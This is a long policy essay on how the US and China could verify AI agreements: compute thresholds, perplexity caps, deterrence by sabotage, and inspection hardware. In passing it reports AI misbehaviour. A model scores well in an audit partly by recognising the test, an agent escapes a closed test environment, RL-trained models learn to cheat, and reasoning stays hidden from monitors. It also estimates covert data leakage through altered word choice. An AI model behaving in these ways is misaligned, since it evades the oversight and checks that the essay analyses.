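An agreement to keep AI models under human control, or to stop them from helping people build weapons, would depend on how the models behave. Some researchers think nobody can yet confirm that behaviour well enough for two rival states to rely on it. They want states to limit something inspectors can count, especially the computing power used in training, and decide later which models are safe.

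Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that a state testing a rival's model would need to know that it had the right model, that the test revealed neither side's secrets, and that the test worked. Better hardware may solve the first two problems. But Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing models so immature that states may still be unable to test for many important properties.

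Developers have trouble telling whether their own models behave well only because they are being tested. Anthropic recently ran an automated audit of four Claude models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. Fable 5.2 got the best score, but it also scored highest for recognising a test, according to the Chinese press account *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). It may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. A foreign inspector would know less about the model than Anthropic does, and the owner could retrain it soon after the inspection.

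Counting chips avoids these problems. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips from a narrow supply chain, and inspecting a chip doesn't change how it works.

Scher and Thiergart would prefer an agreement that required developers to get international approval of a safety case, but they find that hard even to discuss while the understanding of AI safety is so undeveloped. They use the compute spent on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, only as a stand-in for risk, and they say it is only "sometimes" a proxy. Two governments can at least agree on how large a training run was, even though a small run could produce a dangerous model and a large run a harmless one.

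### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan of this kind is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, in the researchers' sense and not the Trump administration's. The halt would last until people could build such systems safely, which could take decades, and existing AI would stay in use. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others.

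The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards. It would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model.

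To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what they do. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rough but plausible rate, they would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A single hidden cluster of this size therefore poses little threat to the ban. Twenty such clusters, costing about $10 million, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between sites would make the training take longer, but Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread training across many sites.

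The agreement would also restrict research, since better algorithms could produce more capable models within the same computing limit. The restrictions would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which is much less precise than counting chips. American and Chinese officials would agree on whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but could easily disagree about whether a paper on more efficient training advances towards superintelligence.

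Of the four tests, a compute limit does best on precise wording and fairly well on observable compliance, at least while large runs need many chips. It does worse on tolerable disclosure because inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues concede that sensitive information might leak.

Shared interest is the hardest requirement for this approach to meet, because a state would accept weak models for itself only if it feared superintelligence more than it wanted to win the AI race. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. They reply that one country cannot solve the problem by stopping alone, because a Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause.

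### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which the research group Epoch AI calls software efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, 3.6 × 10²⁵ after two, and about 2.2 × 10²⁶ after three.

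The lower threshold would weaken just as fast. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, which sixfold annual gains would compound to in about two years and seven months. A developer could then use 10²² FLOP to build, without asking anyone, a model as capable as the strongest the agreement allows today. To hold capability at today's level, the coalition would have to divide both limits by six every year.

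This example probably overstates the problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) points out that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones, so a gain measured at the frontier may mostly disappear at 10²² FLOP. The research restrictions are also meant to slow the gains, and if they worked, they would matter at least as much as the chip limits.

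Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave critics of compute limits new evidence on 4 December 2026, when he disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with far less. California's and New York's AI laws both use 10²⁶ as the threshold for a frontier model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish warned that this threshold alone could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run.

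backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The problem is worse for the existing laws than for the MIRI draft, whose limit is 100 times lower, so a Claude model would have had to use less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be legal under it. Still, if compute becomes a poorer guide each year to what a model can do, states have a reason to limit capability directly.

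### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They set out two principles, quoted in Downes (2026): there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

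The proposal is aimed at AI companies, though governments could adopt it too. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said the pause had a "real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which seems too harsh, since OpenAI did suggest something to measure.

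The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Testers take N tokens of text the model has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

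The expression in square brackets is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4. On average, it would be as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which treats progress in predicting text as the source of most other progress in AI. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before the later and possibly riskier stages of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for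 GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

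Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. It puts GPT-4.5's loss lower, at 0.876, and its score at only 137. A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

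Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Under a cap, a developer wants its model to look bad at predicting text, and it can do this without harming the finished product. It could change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse figure would have almost no effect on sales. To look worse on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which auditors are more likely to catch.

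This problem would be more serious between rival states. A government could demonstrate that its model predicts text at least as well as claimed, but a cap would require it to show that the model is no better than claimed.

The last drawback of a cap is that it would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In the audit of four Claude models, the misalignment score (lower is better) was 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary and concedes OpenAI's opposite worry that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors cannot read it.

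Outsiders also cannot easily compare scores from different companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores depend on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. OpenAI's best internal model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's scale. Compared directly, these figures would make the 2023 model look far better. To compare their models, two governments would have to agree on a common test and keep its text out of both countries' training data.

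A cap might still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still grew 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov doubts that closed models can be assumed to behave similarly, but if they did, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers would shift their effort to whatever the cap did not cover.

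Kaplan would still use loss as an early warning, but would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check these measurements. The added measures would cover some of what perplexity misses, but they require the behavioural tests that a countable limit was meant to make unnecessary.

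### When states could relax a limit

States would eventually need those tests even under a pure compute limit, because they would have to decide whether to raise it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls the event that triggers an increase a "relaxation condition". Finke examined major arms and environmental treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that stated when its goal would be achieved and the treaty would end. Their terms on ending obligations mostly cover a member that wants to leave early.

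A good condition would be accurate, coming true only once the risks were under control, even if companies worked hard to satisfy it on paper. It would also be verifiable, so that nobody could dispute whether it had come true. Finke finds that these two aims generally conflict. "Three years have passed" is verifiable but has nothing to do with safety, and developers could spend the three years preparing to race when the limit expired. "Experts agree that people can control such systems" is more relevant to safety, but governments would argue over who counted as an expert and what to ask them.

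Finke ranks accuracy first, national sovereignty second and verifiability third. This ranking depends on governments fearing AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and Washington and Beijing do not appear to be that afraid today. Less fearful governments would care more about verifiability, so they might settle for a date.

Finke recommends combining the two kinds of condition. The limit would hold for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

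The other plans also eventually depend on safety properties. Altman and Brockman would base their first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Scher and colleagues, as Finke quotes them, would wait for an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work. A compute limit would give scientists time to develop those methods, and they could test many of them on open-weight models without access to either country's secrets. But once the limit rose, each government would want to know whether the other's developers were using the methods, and counting chips would not show this.

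## The case against negotiating an agreement now

Agreements on human control, weapons or computing power would require Washington and Beijing to negotiate and exchange promises. Many officials and analysts think they should not do so yet. Some want the two governments to share what they know about safety without promising anything. Others expect a deal to slow only the country that keeps it, and a few would rely on the threat of sabotage instead.

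### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the mildest of these positions "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he describes each government making its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Experts from both countries would meet to compare new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human operator. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and that they matter less than improving safety methods, because even the leading scientists don't know how to keep more powerful systems safe.

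The United States and China can learn from each other. American researchers have worked on the safety of advanced models for longer. Chinese regulators have four years' experience of making companies register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from this system without copying the speech controls it also supports.

Sheehan rules out a bargain in which China does more on safety and the United States relaxes its chip controls, because safety problems keep changing and a government that works on them only as a "half-hearted concession" will not solve them. If Beijing promised, in return for chips, to test every advanced model for dangerous knowledge of biology, the agreement would have to name a test, and that test might be inadequate for newer models within a year. A developer worried about biological weapons would then write a harder one, but a developer testing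 only because of the agreement could run the old test, report a pass and still comply.

Bargaining can also discourage precautions, since a government cannot win concessions for a precaution it has already taken. If Washington later tightened its chip controls, as it did just before the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese officials would have an excuse to stop testing.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts Sheehan's framework and adds an agenda. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and limits on open-source models.

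MacCarthy and Schonander think two other proposals ask for too much at this stage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with defined red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which neither president made his commitment conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for following it.

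On this view, confirming a rival's safety properties would be welcome but is not required, because a state acting for its own reasons doesn't need proof that its rival is doing the same. Sheehan still expects the talks to produce some evidence. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", Americans cannot rely on their word, but a detailed technical conversation would soon show whether the Chinese side had thought about it. This would build confidence that the other side understands the risk, but it wouldn't confirm a safety property, because a company may overrule experts who understand the danger.

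The evidence from talks also depends on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade. The Americans would have learned very little about China's AI developers from that delegation.

A bigger weakness is that parallel action covers only the precautions each country would take alone. In the earlier example, a month of extra testing cost a country $15 billion but was worth only $10 billion to it. Neither country would do the testing under Sheehan's approach, even though both would gain if both did. Sharing information could change this only by changing what officials believe. If an American briefing on an escaped agent convinced Chinese officials that the month of testing would lower their own risk by 1.6 percentage points instead of one,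 the testing would be worth $16 billion to China alone, giving it a reason to go ahead. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

### Staying ahead of China

The Trump administration objects to global controls on principle. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed letting international bodies create rules for AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump dismissed international control of the technology as "a globalist scheme", according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Trump also said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot"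 and would stay there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the main argument for this position on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). If he is right, an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies to build the most advanced AI, without making it any safer.

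Kratsios also sees no need for a government to order a pause. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), he said on Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop. Any one company could, but its competitors would carry on. ABC News noted that about a week after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, both companies had released new models.

The administration has not rejected all cooperation. In the same interview, Kratsios said that talks with China about avoiding shared risks could be productive. Nextgov reports that a State Department official thinks countries could usefully coordinate on "real-world harms". American officials have objected to slowing down and to new global institutions, but the September incident channel involved neither. At home, Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to runaway systems but continued to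 dismiss many of the warnings about them.

Some analysts add that China would break an agreement or use the talks to win concessions. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts made before the September summit for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. In it, James Lewis said that none of China's past commitments had "particularly come to fruition" and that Xi wanted to extract concessions from Trump while giving up as little as possible. The obvious concession to seek would be on chips, because Chinese officials have raised export controls alongside safety since the Geneva talks. Kevin Allison expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best, because Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party.

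Elly Rostoum cited the cyber deal between the United States and China, and said that any teeth it once had were "pretty much gone". In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by groups based in China had begun to fall in mid-2014, before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The deal had no inspections, so outsiders could not easily tell whether Chinese hackers had stopped or become better at hiding.

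The precedent is a good reason to doubt an unverified promise to slow down, because breaking that promise, like stealing trade secrets, could benefit a country greatly. It is a weaker reason to doubt a promise to keep systems under control, since no government gains from a runaway system. Emily Otto, another contributor to the collection, thinks the two countries have common ground on control. Otto proposes that the United States lead by example and forbid American companies to fully automate their AI research.

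Verification would matter little to people who want to stay ahead whatever happens. If China passed every test, they would still want the larger lead and suspect that the tests had been staged. Bessent's argument, by contrast, depends on a claim about what China will do. Good evidence that Chinese developers had paused would remove his stated reason for carrying on. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, considers this the optimistic reading of his remark and concedes that American policy might not change.

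### China's suspicion of safety talk

Many Chinese commentators think American concern about safety is a pretext for holding China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say the Americans who want to slow AI differ little from those who don't, since both want to contain China. Qi reads Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to protect the American lead.

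A limit on further AI progress would preserve the United States' lead. Washington already denies China advanced chips on security grounds. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe how Anthropic handled Claude Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 that had found unknown flaws in software. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences, and the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. American officials had security reasons for keeping such a model from China, but a Chinese official could fairly conclude that the benefits of "safety" did not extend to China.

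Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for discussing AI with the United States. The first was to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was for Washington to show that its rules bound American companies too, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress says that observers widely took these conditions as a signal from Beijing.

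The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. The government had delayed or restricted the release of several American models, while its review process exempted Chinese open-weight models. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced models from January 2028. But the administration had kept the rules of its review process secret, so Chinese officials could not check that the process was strict with American companies.

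According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked unnamed powers at the Security Council for seeking "digital hegemony". China's complaint is mainly about who writes the rules and whom they bind. Inspections would have to be mutual, because Chinese officials would regard a one-way inspection as authorized spying.

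### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats, an approach they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Suppose the United States started a project in which AI systems improved other AI systems with little human involvement, hoping to reach superintelligence first. China could face a rival it would never catch if the Americans kept control of the result, and would share in the disaster if they lost it. Chinese leaders would therefore want to stop the project before it finished, starting by spying on it. If they judged it dangerous, they could secretly hack the computers and spoil the training. If that failed, they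 could openly attack the power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. American leaders would foresee this and expect to lose their investment, so they would not start the project. The threat of American sabotage would deter Chinese leaders in the same way.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes the situation, because large data centres are fragile and hard to hide. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities, and distinguish ordinary AI services from projects that would provoke an attack. They would stop terrorists by controlling chips and securing model weights rather than by deterrence, and they expect rival states to cooperate on that.

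A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat has to be. Let G be what a state would gain by winning, C what it would lose if a rival wrecked its project, and m the chance that the rival notices and succeeds in wrecking it. If an undisturbed project is sure to succeed, the expected gain from trying is:

(1 − m) × G − m × C

The threat of sabotage deters a state from pursuing superintelligence only if m, the chance that sabotage works, is greater than G / (G + C), where G is the value of dominance and C is what the state loses if it is sabotaged. If the project costs $100 billion and dominance is worth $900 billion, sabotage must work more than 90 per cent of the time. If dominance is worth $10 trillion, the figure rises to about 99 per cent. Deterrence therefore gets harder as superintelligence looks more valuable. A defender of MAIM could answer that a rival whose first attack fails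 can try something stronger, which raises m, and that the risk of war greatly raises C.

Critics doubt that a state could attack a rival's AI project at the right time. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an obvious attack, but MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on intelligence about an unfinished AI project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states might miss a real breakthrough or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. For example, satellite pictures of a data centre may not reveal better algorithms.

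Sabotage of nuclear programmes has a mixed record. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret programme. The Stuxnet computer virus, discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. If an attack damaged only their computers, AI developers could recover faster, because they can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere.

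Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Much of their case is that deterrence has flaws, but so do the alternatives. This argument has some force, because a treaty on superintelligence would also need somebody to detect violations, and governments would have to decide how to respond to them.

MAIM would rely on spying instead of agreed checks, at least at first. It therefore requires that foreign spies be able to get into AI companies, which conflicts with efforts to protect model weights. Spies are also better at finding a secret project than at proving that none exists, so a state that had done nothing wrong could still be attacked. That risk would give it a strong reason to invite inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's facility and report only whether it was building something forbidden.

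### Modest joint steps

The Center for American Progress proposed a middle course shortly before the September talks. It did not expect a treaty, and it agreed with Sheehan that talks do not require trust. But it wanted the two governments to discuss slowing AI development, which MacCarthy and Schonander would put off. It proposed that American officials begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and taking questions.

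It then suggested five things the governments could produce together. They have since agreed to one, a channel for urgent safety concerns. They also set up a continuing dialogue, although the proposal was for a working group that would discuss slowing down. They have not produced the other three, which were a joint statement by the presidents about losing control of AI, a definition of a "genuine security threat", and a declaration that research on alignment and control should be public.

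Publishing safety research needs the least agreement. If only American companies published, Chinese developers could still use the results, and Americans would benefit from safer Chinese systems. The United States could therefore start alone, as Sheehan would recommend.

The incident channel could help even if the two countries relied on deterrence. If one government's AI agent broke into the other's computers by accident, the first government could say so before the other mistook the break-in for sabotage. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe the message.

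Agreeing on what counts as a security threat would be harder, but trying to would test American and Chinese intentions without requiring either side to open a laboratory or reveal a model. Officials could go through past incidents and say whether each one would have justified slowing down. If they couldn't agree about the Hugging Face attack, where many of the facts are public, inspectors would not know what to look for.

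## How a rival could check a claim without learning secrets

Inspectors who knew what to look for would still need access to the evidence, and evidence about an AI system is kept in the same places as its owner's secrets. Much of the disagreement between the four positions is about whether anyone can solve this problem.

### Why states refuse inspections

Two rivals would both save money by limiting their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because unrestricted inspections could end that suspicion.

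A state that fears inspections will be used against it may obstruct them even after it has stopped the activity they are meant to check, as Iraq did. The Iraqi government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments never got enough evidence that the programmes had stopped, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

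Coe and Vaynman turn the trade-off into a mathematical model. Let o stand for how open a state is to inspection, measured by the chance that its rival would detect cheating. An agreement that needs inspections is possible only if:

o_min ≤ o_max

Here o_min is the least openness that would deter the state from cheating, and o_max is the most it can safely allow. Beyond o_max, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement.

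The size of o_min depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if:

[p + (1 − p) × o] × S ≥ p × G − k

In this formula, p is the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds soon, G is the gain from success, k is the project's cost, and S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state would lose if its rival discovered the project. The state also loses S if the project succeeds, because the rival then learns of the new weapon.

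Suppose a secret project costs a state 5 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the state faces a penalty of 100 if the project succeeds or is detected. If success is worth 500, the rival needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting the project to deter cheating. If success is worth 1,000, it needs 94 per cent. If success is worth only 100, the state has no reason to cheat even without inspections.

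A promise is easier to confirm when rivals share an interest in keeping it. A promise not to start a secret project to build a far more capable model needs close checking, because such a project could bring an enormous advantage. A promise to prevent models from escaping needs less checking because no government gains from an escape, though it still needs some because a government might skip precautions to save time.

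*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to see which ones rivals can control. When a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access to tell them apart. When armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, that access exposes more unrelated secrets, so states will allow less of it. Nearly every attempt to control a technology with both features has failed.

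The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the civilian Space Shuttle. American officials thought inspections would reveal too much about their own satellites. Many states accept inspectors at civilian nuclear plants, which also resemble part of a weapons programme, because the plants have little to do with the rest of a country's forces.

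Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both features, and they expect efforts to control its military uses to fail. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Their pessimism applies less to a rule that covers every large model, because inspectors would not have to tell military models from civilian ones. The inspectors could still learn too much, however.

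A better instrument can sometimes let inspectors check a claim with less risk of exposing secrets. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions, with little disruption. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes these detectors and notes that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are now trying to design something similar for data centres.

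### Satellites, spies and inspectors

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A facility of that size needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of proportion to its fairly small building. One program for sorting satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

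Governments can already photograph a data center by satellite without anyone's permission, but the images do not show which AI model is running inside. Spies and hackers might find out, though their government may be unable to share the evidence without exposing its source. Other countries would then have to take its word.

With the owner's permission, inspectors could enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately. The inspectors would learn the size and layout of the data centre but would not need to see any weights or code. Future chips might report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a chip that replies very quickly must be close to the server, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answer.

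Counting chips does not show how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers declare their large computing clusters and the work each one does. A rival would need to check whether the declared work took place, whether it followed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the developer had chips outside the declared clusters. A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks.

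Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each could cover all four points if fully developed. They designed the scheme for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so it might miss a small group running one dangerous model.

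### Chips and devices that record what ran

Many chips already have secure boot, a security feature meant to stop them running unapproved system software. The approved software could sign a record of every job, including which model produced which output. A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program uses it. An inspector's test could then run on a secret model and release only "pass" or "fail". Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

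In theory, this method could confirm the most while giving away the fewest secrets, but both sides would have to trust the chip. American inspectors would rely on Huawei chips, and Chinese inspectors on Nvidia chips. Security features like these have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 flaws that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

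Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a separate secure processor beside each AI chip to do the checking, possibly in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or refuse to let forbidden work run. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues think the most thorough network monitoring would require redesigned hardware around the chips, and that precise checking might need millions of devices. A government may also hesitate to install equipment that could disable its own data centres.

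A cheaper option is to watch only the cables that enter and leave a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that copies the traffic and turns it into hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing them. The inspector receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The owner, who has kept the data, must then send the matching data to a secure facility that checks them against the declared work. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's parts of the device, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust.

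If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. If only one record in a million were false, the chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Random checks can therefore expose large-scale cheating but will usually miss a single forbidden act.

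The owner could also hide information in the model's answers by slightly changing the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Checking the answers more exactly would reduce the leak. The device was still a design in June 2026, though the researchers expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

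### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can check that a particular model wrote a particular answer by giving a trusted copy of the model the same question and comparing the answers. The two may differ even when everyone is honest, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Researchers in one experiment ran the same question through the same model 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers.

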